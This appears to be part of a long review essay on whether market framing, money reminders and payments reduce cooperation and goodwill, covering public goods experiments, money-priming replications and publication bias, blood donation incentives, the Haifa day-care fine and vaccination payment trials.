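If names work by suggesting what to expect, the same name should have different effects where people associate it with different things. Eriksson and Strimling describe a public goods experiment, run in Switzerland and Germany, in which one version of the game used the word "community". People who saw the word contributed more in Switzerland but less in Germany. The experimenters attributed this to the German word *Gemeinschaft*, which they said has pleasant associations in Switzerland and, for historical reasons, unpleasant ones in Germany. They proposed this explanation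 after the fact, but it fits the argument that the meaning of a market is partly a local convention.

Bernold and colleagues' results are harder to fit to either explanation. They asked each player how much she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, so her answers didn't depend on what she expected the others to do. On this measure the Wall Street players were more generous than the Community players, so the name hadn't made them care less. It hadn't made them more pessimistic either. Before the first of the ten rounds, they expected the others to contribute 11.2 points on average, while Community players expected 11.0.

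The gap opened up during play. Contributions under the Wall Street name fell from 10.5 points in the first round to 4.6 in the last. Players whose earlier choices had marked them as caring about others went from contributing 76 percent of their points to 67 percent under Community, and from 49 percent to 29 percent under Wall Street. Perhaps the Wall Street players took a low contribution as a sign that everyone was out for themselves, while the Community players took it as a mistake. If so, the name affected expectations, but only after players had a disappointing experience. There were only two sessions under each name, so the Wall Street sessions may also have gone badly by chance.

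### Selling a defective good

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2024). In a preregistered experiment in Toulouse, 453 people chose whether to gain some money at the expense of another participant, who had no say. Half of the wordings described the choice as one between "X" and "Y". The others called the two people "Seller" and "Buyer" and described the selfish option as selling a good with a defect that makes the buyer enjoy it less. The amounts of money were the same.

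Each participant made 20 such choices at a time. On average, people chose the selfish option 8.9 times out of 20 with the neutral wording and 11.7 times with the market wording, an increase of 14 percentage points. The buyer could do nothing, so the sellers can't have been protecting themselves against a buyer they expected to cheat.

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe used the choices to estimate how much people dislike being further ahead of the other person. The weight on this dislike was 0.194 under the neutral wording and 0.099 under the market wording. In one of the choices, for example, selling earns the seller 20 points (50 cents) and costs the buyer 130 points (€3.25), which widens the gap between them by 150 points. With the neutral weight, that feels like a loss of about 29 points, more than the 20 gained, so the average person keeps the good. With the market weight, it feels like a loss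 of about 15 points, so the average person sells.

They also estimated a second motive, which they call Kantian. A person with this motive asks what would happen to her if everyone acted as she does and she were the buyer. The weight of this motive hardly differed between the wordings (0.258 and 0.228). So the market wording seems to have weakened people's concern about inequality but had little effect on their willingness to imagine swapping roles.

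These estimates call for caution because they are based only on people who changed at least one choice during the experiment. In a narrower group, whose changes mostly fitted the theory, the difference in concern about inequality was no longer significant. The effect on choices also depended on another detail of the instructions. When Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe told people at the start that they had an equal chance of being the seller or the buyer, the gap between separate groups shrank from 14 points to 3, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

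Surprisingly, wording mattered here even though renaming dictator games had no effect. One likely reason is that Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe changed much more than a name. They gave participants a role, an action called "Sell" and a short story about a defective good. Someone who would never take €3.25 from a stranger to gain 50 cents might do it as a seller, because sellers are expected to sell and buyers to look out for themselves.

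This would change what people think is acceptable, which isn't quite the same as changing what they want or what they expect from a partner. Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019) argue for this kind of explanation in *Rhetoric matters*. In their dictator games, wording brought certain norms to mind, which then influenced people's choices. Columbus and colleagues also suggest that a market name may make people see more conflict between their own interests and their partner's. An estimate of how much people dislike being ahead can't distinguish these explanations from a real loss of concern for others.

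The two sets of results are compatible. Changing only the name of a game has a modest effect, which seems to come mainly from players' expectations about each other. Describing a choice in detail as a sale makes some people more willing to gain at another's expense, even when they have nothing to expect from the other person. The first finding is supported by more experiments, while the second rests largely on one. That experiment is larger and better designed than most, and selling someone a defective good is closer to what critics of markets worry about than playing a game with "Wall Street" in the title. But it still tests only the effect of wording, and experiments with real bargaining are a better guide to how traders behave.

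### How easily could the harm be undone?

If a name lowers cooperation only by making people pessimistic about what others will do, they are still willing to cooperate when they expect others to. In the worked example, raising the expected chance of cooperation from 0.4 back to 0.6 is enough to make the player cooperate again. Cooperation might also recover if the game had a new name, if players heard that most people cooperated last time, or if one player went first, as Ellingsen and colleagues arranged.

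But pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If two players each put the chance that the other will cooperate at 0.4 and both defect, each has good reason to lower that estimate. If both lower it to 0.2, bringing back the Community name, which added 0.2 in the example, would only raise it to 0.4, and they would keep defecting. Each would need to see the other cooperate, and neither has a reason to go first.

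Expectations can also carry over from one situation to another. In Ockenfels and Schier's *Games as frames* (2020), some people played trust games and others played stag-hunt games, in which cooperating pays best as long as the partner cooperates too. Nobody learned how their partners had behaved. In the next game, those who had played trust games expected less cooperation from others. Neither game was labelled a market, but the result suggests that a setting that makes people think about being exploited can affect how they see the next one.

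A change in what people want may be just as easy to reverse. In part of Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe's experiment, 233 people made the same choices under both wordings in a session of less than an hour, as sellers in the market version and between X and Y in the neutral one. Some started with the market version and others with the neutral one. They chose the selfish option 7 percentage points more often under the market wording. Among people who saw the market wording first, those whom the instructions reminded that they could have been the buyer chose the selfish option 18 percentage points less often than those who got no reminder.

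So knowing whether a label changes what people want or what they expect doesn't tell us whether it does lasting damage. Bernold and colleagues came closer to testing for lasting damage by letting players donate some of their earnings to a carbon offset project at the end of each session. How players had divided money at the start predicted their donations better than their contributions in the public goods game did, so a player who had stopped contributing hadn't necessarily become less willing to give.

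## Do reminders of money make people less helpful?

Calling a game a market changes how people see the choice they face. A reminder of money is more indirect, since it comes before a choice that may have nothing to do with money. If such reminders alone made people less helpful, the harm would be hard to avoid, because most people handle money or see prices every day.

*The Psychological Consequences of Money* (Vohs, Mead and Goode, 2006) reported nine experiments on money cues with students in the United States and Canada. In the version the researchers used most, students rearranged jumbled words into phrases. Half the phrases in the money group were about money ("a high-paying salary"), while the comparison group had neutral ones ("it is cold outside"). In another version, students played Monopoly. The researchers then cleared the board, left $4,000 of play money in sight and asked the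 students to imagine a rich future. Four of the experiments ended with a chance to help, and each time the money group helped less.

| Money cue | Chance to help | People | Average help with cue | Average help without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases | Code data sheets for the experimenter | 39 | 5.1 sheets | 8.5 sheets |
| Phrases | Explain a task to a confused stranger | 44 | 67 seconds | 148 seconds |
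| Monopoly money | Pick up 27 spilled pencils | 36 | 18.0 pencils | 20.3 pencils |
| Phrases | Give some of $2 to a student fund | 44 | $0.77 | $1.34 |

Vohs and colleagues think that money makes people feel self-sufficient, because someone with money can get things done without asking for favours. On this account, thinking about money leads people to pursue their own goals, keep their distance and expect others to look after themselves. This would also explain why students who had seen a money cue worked on a hard puzzle for about five minutes before asking for help, compared with three minutes for the others. They would be less helpful to a confused stranger because they assume the stranger should work out the instructions alone, not because they have become greedy.

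A third group in the Monopoly experiment kept only $200 in play money and imagined being short of money. They picked up about as many pencils as the comparison group, who had also played Monopoly but were left with no play money. Vohs and colleagues suggest that the thought of being rich may therefore matter more than the thought of money. That limits what we can learn about markets from the experiments, since many people think about money mainly when they don't have enough.

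The results are also more consistent than such small experiments should produce. The nine experiments had between 36 and 61 people each, according to the supporting material that Vohs and colleagues published. With 20 people in each group, an experiment has only about an even chance of a significant result if the true effect is 0.65, which is roughly what they found for three of the four kinds of help. Four such experiments would all give significant results about one time in sixteen. The p-values for the four comparisons in the table are all between about 0.04 and 0.05, just under the usual threshold, but a real effect of that size should have produced some much smaller ones. Vohs and colleagues later corrected some of the statistics for pencils and donations, but the corrections don't remove this problem.

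### Attempts to repeat the findings

The best-known failures to replicate a money-cue experiment concern political opinions rather than helping. In 2013 Eugene Caruso, Vohs and two colleagues reported experiments in which money cues made people more favourable to free markets and social inequality. Klein and colleagues' Many Labs project (2014) included one of these experiments in a set that 36 laboratories repeated. Rohrer, Pashler and Harris (2015), in *Do subtle reminders of money change people's political views?*, repeated four of them with large samples and found an average effect of 0.03. Rohrer's team later learned that Caruso's team had left several null results out of its article. About 2 percent of the results from the two replication projects were statistically significant, fewer than chance alone would usually produce.

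Caruso then ran a broader test with Shapira and Landy (2017), using several kinds of money cue and several measures of how people see themselves and others. The three experiments had 4,649 participants. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Systematic Research Investigates Effects of Money on Thinking, Behavior*, Caruso says that no cue consistently affected any measure. Unscrambling phrases about money made people report feeling more self-sufficient, but the other cues didn't. These experiments are more relevant to self-sufficiency than the ones about politics, but they relied on self-reports and didn't exactly repeat the 2006 experiments.

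*The Effect of Money Priming on Self-Focus in the Imitation-Inhibition Task* describes a preregistered test that measured self-focus by reaction time rather than by asking people. In Cologne, 147 people lifted one of two fingers when a letter appeared on a screen, while watching a picture of a hand that lifted either the same finger or the other one. People are slower when the hand lifts the other finger, and earlier research had found that this delay shrinks when they are focused on themselves. The delay was 59 milliseconds when the hand lay on banknotes and 64 when it lay on postcards. But it was shorter with banknotes only among people who saw the postcards first. Among those who saw the banknotes first, it was slightly longer with banknotes. If money makes people focus on themselves, this experiment suggests that the effect is small and doesn't appear consistently.

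In *Money Priming Can Change People's Thoughts, Feelings, Motivations, and Behaviors*, Vohs (2015) responded to the failed replications by arguing that money may mean different things to different people. Three of the five original experiments on politics took place at the University of Chicago, which is famous for free-market economics, so students there may have linked money with markets more closely than other people do. Vohs also pointed to the wider evidence, which by then included 165 money-cue experiments from 18 countries, and listed dozens of positive results, including many in which money cues made people less helpful or generous.

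Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks (2016) argue in *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects* that a count like this is weak evidence if unsuccessful experiments are less likely to be included. They calculated that 86 percent of the results in the 2006 article and the one on politics were significant, when experiments of that size should have succeeded only about 55 percent of the time. Many of the effects in Vohs's list were only just large enough to be significant. They also found the Chicago explanation hard to reconcile with the list, which includes positive results from business managers and from children as young as four.

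Vadillo and colleagues found irregularities with all four of the bias tests they used. One of the tests, based on how many of the significant p-values are very small, also gave some sign of a real effect, but that depended mostly on three unusually strong results. Some entries in Vohs's list have other problems. Two are experiments by Chatterjee, Rose and Sinha, one with an effect size of 1.62. The blog post *Primed to lose* discusses an article in which Pashler and colleagues describe "troubling oddities" in that team's data.

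### How an average of 0.31 can come from nothing

The average effect of 0.31 mentioned earlier comes from *A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming* by Lodder, Ong and colleagues (2019). They searched for all available money-cue experiments and included 246, of which 100 were unpublished. The 95 percent confidence interval is narrow, from 0.26 to 0.36, but selective publication could produce the same average even if money cues did nothing.

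Suppose that the true effect is exactly zero and that researchers run 1,000 experiments with 20 people in each group.

1. The groups still differ by luck. The measured effects scatter around zero, typically by about 0.3 in either direction.
2. With groups this small, a difference is significant only if it is larger than about 0.64. Luck produces one that large in the predicted direction in 2.5 percent of experiments, so there are 25 "successes". Their average effect is about 0.77.
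3. All 25 successes become public, but only 35 of the other 975 experiments do. The average effect in those 35 is about −0.02.
4. Someone who averages the 60 public experiments gets (25 × 0.77 − 35 × 0.02) / 60, which is 0.31.

Adding more experiments selected in the same way would narrow the confidence interval without bringing the average any closer to zero.

Researchers could produce 25 successes by chance with far fewer than 1,000 experiments if they chose which outcomes to report. If each team measures five unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one works, the chance of a success rises from 2.5 to about 12 percent, so about 210 experiments would be enough.

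The inflation is much smaller in large studies. With 200 people in each group, an effect of 0.20 is statistically significant, and the experiments that reach significance by luck show an average effect of only 0.23. Researchers can look for this pattern with a funnel plot, which shows each experiment's effect against its precision. Without bias, small experiments should scatter widely on both sides of the average and large ones should lie close to it, forming a symmetrical funnel. If small experiments with weak or negative results are missing, one side of the funnel has fewer points.

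Lodder and colleagues found a lopsided funnel of this kind, and large differences between groups of experiments:

| Experiments | Number | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 246 | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.36 |
| Published | 146 | 0.42 | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Unpublished | 100 | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| Preregistered | 47 | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| Measuring behaviour, published | 31 | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.02 |
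| Measuring behaviour, unpublished | 11 | 0.22 | −0.09 to 0.52 |
| Measuring helpfulness | 10 | 0.67 | 0.37 to 0.97 |
| Handling money in a laboratory, measuring behaviour | 13 | 0.92 | 0.52 to 1.31 |

The average effect in the preregistered experiments was almost exactly zero, and their funnel plot was symmetrical. In an analysis that also controlled for precision and publication status, effects were 0.34 lower in preregistered experiments than in the others. We would expect these results if selective reporting had produced most of the overall average effect.

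The preregistered experiments hardly tested whether money cues affect helping. Only one of the 47 measured behaviour, while 38 measured "system justification", the belief that the existing social order is fair. They are strong evidence that money cues don't change this belief. The evidence against an effect on helping is mostly indirect. It comes from signs of bias in the published experiments and much weaker results in the unpublished ones.

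Lodder and colleagues also tried to estimate what the average effects would be without selective publication. For helpfulness, the effect fell from 0.67 to 0.34, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.97, which is compatible with no effect or a very large one. For trust, it fell from 0.50 to 0.02, though only five experiments had measured trust. Money cues probably have a much smaller effect on helping than the original experiments suggested, and perhaps none.

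### Handling real money

The strongest remaining evidence for an effect comes from experiments in which people handle money instead of seeing pictures or reading words. The 13 laboratory experiments that did this and measured behaviour had an average effect of 0.92, and Lodder and colleagues found no sign of publication bias among them. Their corrected estimate was 0.77, with a wide interval from 0.08 to 1.46. But tests for bias often miss it when there are so few experiments, and the results varied greatly between experiments.

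Some of the largest effects come from Agata Gasiorowska and colleagues' studies of Polish children. Vohs lists three experiments in which children who had handled money were less helpful, with effects of 3.02, 1.24 and 1.18, and a fourth in which they were less generous, with an effect of 1.05. Each experiment had 64 to 129 children. When the children only saw posters of money, the effects on generosity were smaller, at 0.36 and 0.63.

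Selective publication can't easily explain these results. With 129 children, an effect of about 0.35 would have been statistically significant, and chance would almost never produce one of 1.24. Either handling money made the children less helpful, or something else about the experiments did. For example, the children might have guessed what the adults expected, or the adults might have unintentionally treated the two groups differently. Lodder and colleagues point out that a pooled analysis can't readily detect such problems.

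The effect of 3.02 is especially hard to believe. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random child from the comparison group would be more helpful than a random child from the money group 98 percent of the time. Even the height difference between men and women is only about 1.5, according to Replication Index's *Junk Studies Pollute the Literature*. The other three effects are more plausible but still very large, and all four experiments come from overlapping teams. A large preregistered replication by researchers with no stake in the result would be better evidence than another pooled analysis.

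Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Vohs also lists two French experiments that compared pedestrians who had just withdrawn cash with others who had walked past the cash machine. Those who had withdrawn cash were slightly less helpful (effects of 0.33 and 0.25). But people choose whether to withdraw cash, and someone who has just put banknotes in a wallet may have good reason to be wary of strangers.

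Newer research has not settled the question. In 2024, Koruk and Mandrik reported two experiments on money cues and attitudes to sustainable consumption, with effects of 1.44 and 1.55, which Replication Index finds surprisingly large. The experiments measured how much people agreed with three statements about protecting the environment, not whether they helped anyone. Koruk and Mandrik also listed 19 earlier money-cue studies, 18 of which had positive results, counting near misses. Replication Index estimates that only about 35 percent of the positive studies would succeed again if repeated exactly, though the figure could be anywhere from 10 to 64 percent.

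### Reminders of markets and of banking

Reminders of trade may not have the same effect as reminders of money. In *The Causal Effect of Market Priming on Trust*, Al-Ubaydli, Houser and colleagues (2013) showed people phrases about markets and trade before they played a trust game with anonymous strangers. Compared with people who weren't shown these phrases, they expected strangers to be more trustworthy and were more willing to trust them with money. This fits the civilising view and is the opposite of the effect that money cues supposedly have.

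The result deserves the same caution as the experiments on money cues, because it relies on a similarly subtle reminder. Even if it holds, it concerns what people expect of others. People who think of markets may expect strangers to honour a deal without becoming more generous themselves.

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested a different cue in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*. They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. The employees could earn $20 on each toss and knew beforehand which side would win. Nobody could check an individual's answers, but honest reports should average about 50 percent wins. Before the tosses, some employees answered questions about their jobs at the bank, and the others about everyday matters such as watching television. Those asked about their jobs reported 58.2 percent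 wins, while those asked about everyday matters reported 51.6 percent, which is close to chance.

If the employees lied only about losing tosses, those who had been thinking about their jobs misreported about one losing toss in six. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the culture of banking encourages dishonesty. But the gap between the groups is only 6.6 percentage points. With about 1,280 coin tosses, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 5.5 points about one time in twenty.

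Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in dishonesty when they thought about their work. The original result may have been a fluke, or the first bank may have had an unusually bad culture. Banks that agree to let researchers test their employees' honesty may also have less to hide than banks that refuse. In the original study, people who worked in other industries did not report more wins after thinking about their jobs, although they too worked for pay in a market economy. So if the effect is real, it probably comes more from the norms at particular banks than from markets in general.

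## Does paying for good deeds drive out goodwill?

Paying people to help doesn't just remind them of money. It also changes what they get for helping, so we might expect them to help more. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors could instead reduce their number. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow were sceptical. But according to *Economic rewards to motivate blood donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013), the World Health Organization and several national blood agencies maintained for nearly 40 years that paying donors harms both the quantity and the safety of the blood supply.

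### Paying for blood

For most of that time, hardly anyone had tested the idea. Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, knew of only one earlier attempt, a 1973 questionnaire that asked economics students whether they would give blood at various prices. They ran an experiment in Gothenburg with 262 students who were not already donors. After a nurse explained blood donation, the researchers randomly assigned the students to three rooms, where they could sign up for the health examination that Swedish donors have to pass. In the room that offered no payment, 43 percent agreed. In the room that offered 50 kronor (about $7), 33 percent agreed, and in the room where students could keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity, 44 percent did.

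Titmuss would have expected the ten-point drop, but it could easily be due to chance. With about 87 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 4.

The experiment is often cited for its result among women. The share of women who agreed fell from 52 to 30 percent when the researchers offered money, but was 53 percent when they could give the money away. About a third of men agreed, whatever the offer. But Mellström and Johannesson hadn't planned this comparison, and they warn that the experiment was too small for it. Researchers who split an inconclusive result into subgroups will often find one that looks significant. The difference between how men and women responded to the payment was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086), so the result for women is a hypothesis to test in a larger study.

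Much larger studies of actual donors have found that rewards increase donations. Macis argues on a World Bank blog that the earlier evidence came from unrepresentative samples and hypothetical questions, and that the field studies he reviewed with Lacetera and Slonim refute it. In Italy, a paid day off work raised annual donations by 40 percent, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*. Of the rewards in the review, only a free cholesterol test did not increase donations.

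*Rewarding Altruism* reports an experiment that Lacetera, Macis and Slonim ran with nearly 100,000 people. People eligible for a reward were more likely to give blood and also brought other donors along. The effect on giving was larger for more valuable rewards. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, reports that in Argentina only the more valuable rewards increased donations, and that the blood was as safe as before.

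Some of these gains come at the expense of other blood drives. The same team studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross drives and found that a substantial part of the increase came from donors who skipped a nearby drive without rewards, according to the abstract quoted in Blattman's *Markets in bloody everything*. A blood service that looked only at the drives with rewards would overestimate how much extra blood it was getting.

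The rewards in the 2013 review ranged from T-shirts and coupons to time off work, and people may see these differently from cash. In the sofa survey by Imada and colleagues, offering a candy bar lowered the ratings less than half as much as offering fifty cents. So the field studies are good evidence that rewards don't generally deter blood donors, but weaker evidence about small cash payments. The Gothenburg experiment tested cash but was too small to give a clear answer.

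### The day-care fine

The most famous example of money backfiring is a fine for parents who collected their children late from day care. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa that closed at four in the afternoon. When parents were late, a teacher had to stay with the children. Four weeks into the study, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late, then removed it twelve weeks later. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the figures in the article.

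| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The study covered only ten centres, but lateness rose more in every centre with the fine than in any centre without it. If the fine had made no difference, that would happen only one time in 210.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres and found the same pattern. This time it tracked each family's lateness separately, and the families who had been late most often at the start increased their lateness the most. The same team ran both studies, so this replication is less reassuring than an independent one would be.

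Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were late. The contract with the parents didn't mention lateness, so they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and they might have worried that the centre would expel their child. Parents could infer from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, which would have paid a babysitter for 30 to 40 minutes. They tested this over several weeks by coming late, and when the fine ended they still had no reason to fear anything worse. Many people take the result as proof that the fine destroyed the parents' sense of obligation to the teachers, but if this explanation is right, that sense of obligation may not have changed.

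Parents in a French town responded the opposite way. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) studied Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining parents for late pick-ups at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town had consulted parents first and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the children as a last resort.

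The threat of exclusion fits Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation well, since parents in Asnières knew they could face worse than a fine. But the town changed several things at once and had no comparison group. Late pick-ups were also rarer there to begin with, at about 0.6 percent before the fine, compared with roughly 5 percent in Haifa.

### Small payments and big ones

Gneezy and Rustichini also tested the effect of very small payments. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) reports the results, and the working paper, *Pay Enough* (1998), lists every participant's score. In one experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those who were paid nothing for correct answers solved 28.4 on average. Those paid a tenth of a shekel (about three cents) per correct answer solved 23.1, while those paid one or three shekels solved about 34.

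The task in the other experiment is closer to a good deed. On charity days in Israel, high-school students go from door to door in pairs to collect donations. Thirty unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels each. Thirty pairs who were paid the equivalent of 1 percent of what they collected averaged 154, and thirty who were paid 10 percent averaged 219.

These numbers are weaker evidence than the article's title suggests. If small payments had no effect, there would still be about a one in ten chance of each drop. Part of the difference comes from students who scored or collected nothing. Eight of the 40 students paid a tenth of a shekel got every question wrong or didn't try, compared with four of the unpaid students. Nine pairs on 1 percent came back with no money, compared with three unpaid pairs. But the top ten pairs on 1 percent also collected less, an average of 316 shekels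 compared with 439 for the top ten unpaid pairs.

"Pay enough" is also an optimistic summary. Ten percent only brought the charity collectors back to roughly where they had been without pay. The same happened in the two experiments in which Heyman and Ariely measured real effort. Students who dragged balls across a screen did no more for $4 than for nothing. In the other, 90 students worked on a number puzzle that had no solution, and those who expected $5 gave up slightly sooner than those who expected nothing. (The difference could be due to chance.)

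The statistical errors in Heyman and Ariely's article are hard to resolve because the data are lost. Bauer and Ariely (2021), in *Expression of Concern*, list 13 errors, including six where the correction would make a significant result non-significant. Francis (2023), in *Letter to the Editors of Psychological Science*, suspects that Heyman and Ariely copied t-values from their software and mistakenly labelled them F. For comparisons like these, F is the square of t. One comparison, for example, has F = 2.52 and p = 0.014. An F of 2.52 should give p = 0.116, but a t of 2.52 gives the reported 0.014. Relabelling the F-values as t-values removes all but one of the errors.

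This would make the significance levels correct, but the comparison between no pay and ten cents in the ball-dragging experiment has a value of 12.15. If that is t, and the groups were about equal in size, the effect size is about 3, which is as hard to believe as the largest effect in the experiments on Polish children.

People seem to expect more from a small payment when they compare it directly with no payment. Gneezy and Rustichini let other students choose how to pay the participants, and rewarded these students according to how well the participants did. Of 53 students, 46 chose to pay a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer out of their own earnings, although unpaid participants did better. In the charity experiment, 19 out of 25 made the same mistake. These students were comparing payment with no payment, as were the British participants in Imada and colleagues' second survey,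 who rated every offer in turn. So employers and charities may offer small payments because they are comparing options that the person receiving the offer never sees.

The Swiss nuclear waste survey, in which an offer of money halved support, covered 305 residents. In another survey of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent, according to the blog post *Crowding-out* (2013). Both drops are too large to be due to chance. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, the economists who ran the surveys, found that the amount of money made no significant difference. Support may have fallen because residents disliked being bribed, or because they wondered how dangerous the site must be if the government was willing to pay them, and the drop alone doesn't show which.

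### Why an offer of money might put people off

Several mechanisms could produce these results, and they have different implications for how to avoid the problem.

A payment or fine can give people new information. In Haifa, parents may have learned that lateness had no serious consequences. The Swiss residents may have taken the payment as a warning about the waste. People can also conclude that the person offering money doesn't trust them to act well without it, or that others are not doing their share. Deschamps and Pénin describe prisoner's dilemma-type experiments by Mulder and colleagues, in which players seemed to infer from sanctions that the others were unwilling to cooperate. Sanctions could reduce cooperation among players who had initially trusted each other. Conditional cooperators would react this way even if they cared about the others as much as before.

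Payment can also reduce the credit people get for being generous. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed this explanation in 2006. Janssen and Mendys had built a similar model of blood donation in *The Price of a Price* (2001), in which altruists and egoists all want social approval. Suppose 100 people in a town give blood for nothing, and their neighbours rightly think they are all generous. The hospital then starts paying, and another 100 people give blood for the money. The neighbours can't tell the two groups apart, so if they assume a donor is generous, they are now wrong half the time. Someone who gave blood partly to be well thought of now has much less reason to do it, and $7 may not make up for that.

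Mellström and Johannesson included the charity option to test this idea. If people dislike payment because it weakens their inner motivation, the option shouldn't matter, since anyone who receives 50 kronor can give it to charity afterwards. If they care about how they look, it should help, because it lets them turn down the money where others can see. Agreement rose from 33 to 44 percent, but the difference could be due to chance. None of the students who turned down the paid offer gave the money as a reason, but this isn't strong evidence against the theory, because few people would admit that they give blood to impress others.

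A third explanation is that money changes which norm people apply. Heyman and Ariely describe this as a switch from a social market to a money market, which can turn a favour into a badly paid job. Gneezy and Rustichini's intelligence test fits this explanation, because students did worse with a tiny payment than with none, but much better with a larger one.

Heyman and Ariely also predicted that people would make the switch if someone told them explicitly that they would not be paid. Imada and colleagues tested this and found that the average rating was only 0.37 points lower when the story said there would be no payment than when it didn't mention it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Together with the finding that a price tag on the candy hardly mattered, this suggests that talk of money doesn't change the norm by itself, and that any switch requires an actual offer of cash.

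The right remedy depends on why the incentive backfires. If a day-care centre's fine reassures parents that nothing worse will happen when they are late, the centre can add a more serious penalty for repeated lateness. If payment makes blood donors look less generous, the blood service can pay them in private or let them give the money to charity. If cash makes a favour feel like a job, the organiser could give a present instead, or pay a proper wage.

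### Presence and size

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish two ways in which an incentive can weaken other motives. Categorical crowding out comes from the presence of an incentive, whatever its size, while marginal crowding out increases as the incentive gets larger.

Imagine a volunteer who puts in 8 units of effort for nothing. Any payment at all costs 5 units of goodwill, and each unit of money adds 2 units of effort. This is categorical crowding out:

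| Payment | Effort from goodwill | Effort from money | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

A payment of 1 lowers effort by 3, and a payment of 5 raises it by 5. A payment of 2.5 leaves effort unchanged, so the organiser should pay either more than that or nothing.

If each unit of money reduces goodwill by half a unit, with no fixed loss, a payment of 1 raises effort by 1.5 and a payment of 5 raises it by 7.5. Every payment raises effort, but by a quarter less than the organiser would expect from the money alone. If each unit of money reduced goodwill by 3 units, larger payments would lower effort further until there was no goodwill left to lose.

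The results from Haifa look more like the categorical kind, since a tiny payment lowered effort and a larger one brought it back up. So do the Swiss surveys, where offering money had an effect regardless of the amount, although the money never made up for the loss. In Argentina, small rewards didn't change blood donations and large ones increased them. The small rewards may have roughly made up for the goodwill they drove out, or they may have been too small for anyone to care about.

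The last row of the table also shows why Titmuss's question has two parts. The volunteer now does more good than before (13 units instead of 8), but only 3 units come from goodwill. Researchers use "crowding out" to mean either a fall in the total or a weaker motive, so studies can seem to contradict each other when they don't. Frey and Jegen, who surveyed evidence from many countries, concluded that crowding out is real and can "in specific cases" outweigh the ordinary effect of a price. That is compatible with the blood drives, where the total nearly always went up. A hospital that needs blood may care only about the total, but someone who worries, as Sandel does, about how payment affects people's character will also care how much of it comes from goodwill.

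The organiser can't tell from the total effort what motivates the volunteer, but can find out by ending the payment. If the volunteer's goodwill comes back, effort returns to 8. If it doesn't, effort falls to 3, and the organiser would have done better never to pay.

### After the payments stop

Parents kept arriving late after the day-care centres dropped the fine, which suggests lasting damage. But Gneezy and Rustichini followed them for only four more weeks in the first study and three in the second, which is little time to unlearn a habit. Parents may also have learned that lateness has no serious consequences, and they would still know that after the fine ended.

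Blood donors behaved differently. In the experiment with nearly 100,000 people, donations dipped briefly after the rewards ended. Lacetera and colleagues attribute the dip to donors who had moved their donations to the period with rewards. Donors have to wait between donations, so anyone who came early for a gift card would miss the next drive, however generous they were. In *Time for Blood*, Lacetera and Macis (2012) found that Italian donors who lost their right to the paid day off still gave more often than they had before they gained it. If the reward had reduced their goodwill, we would expect them to have given less often than before. Perhaps giving blood had become a habit.

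The most direct test of persistence and spillover comes from vaccination. In Sweden, Schneider, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2023) compared people who had been randomly offered money for a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine with people who had not. Scimex's *Paying people to get vaccinated likely not a bad option* reports that more than 5,000 people took part, and that those in the paid group were as likely to get a second and third dose without payment, and as quick to do so. In surveys, they felt as much civic responsibility as the others, trusted vaccination providers as much and thought the vaccine as safe. Schneider and colleagues could rule out even small negative effects, whereas many studies with no significant result are too small to find one. In a companion study, telling some of more than 3,000 Americans about state programmes that paid people to get vaccinated did no harm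 either.

In a later trial, much the same team found that a guaranteed $20 raised vaccination by 13 percentage points in the short run and 9 in the long run (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2024, *Incentives to Vaccinate*). The gap probably narrowed because some people in the unpaid group got vaccinated later. Payment did not reduce future vaccinations, and it had a beneficial spillover, as relatives of people in the paid group also became more likely to get vaccinated.

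These trials are much larger than the experiments that made crowding out famous, and they observed what people did over months instead of minutes. Titmuss could still be right in some cases. *It Remains an Open Question Whether Financial Incentives for Vaccination Diminish Trust* points out that people already trusted the vaccines when the researchers offered money. With a newly approved vaccine, they might take the offer as a sign that something was wrong with it, as the Swiss residents may have done with the waste site. Schneider told the University of Zurich that the results, which come from moderate payments in a rich Western country, may not apply to poorer countries or very large sums.

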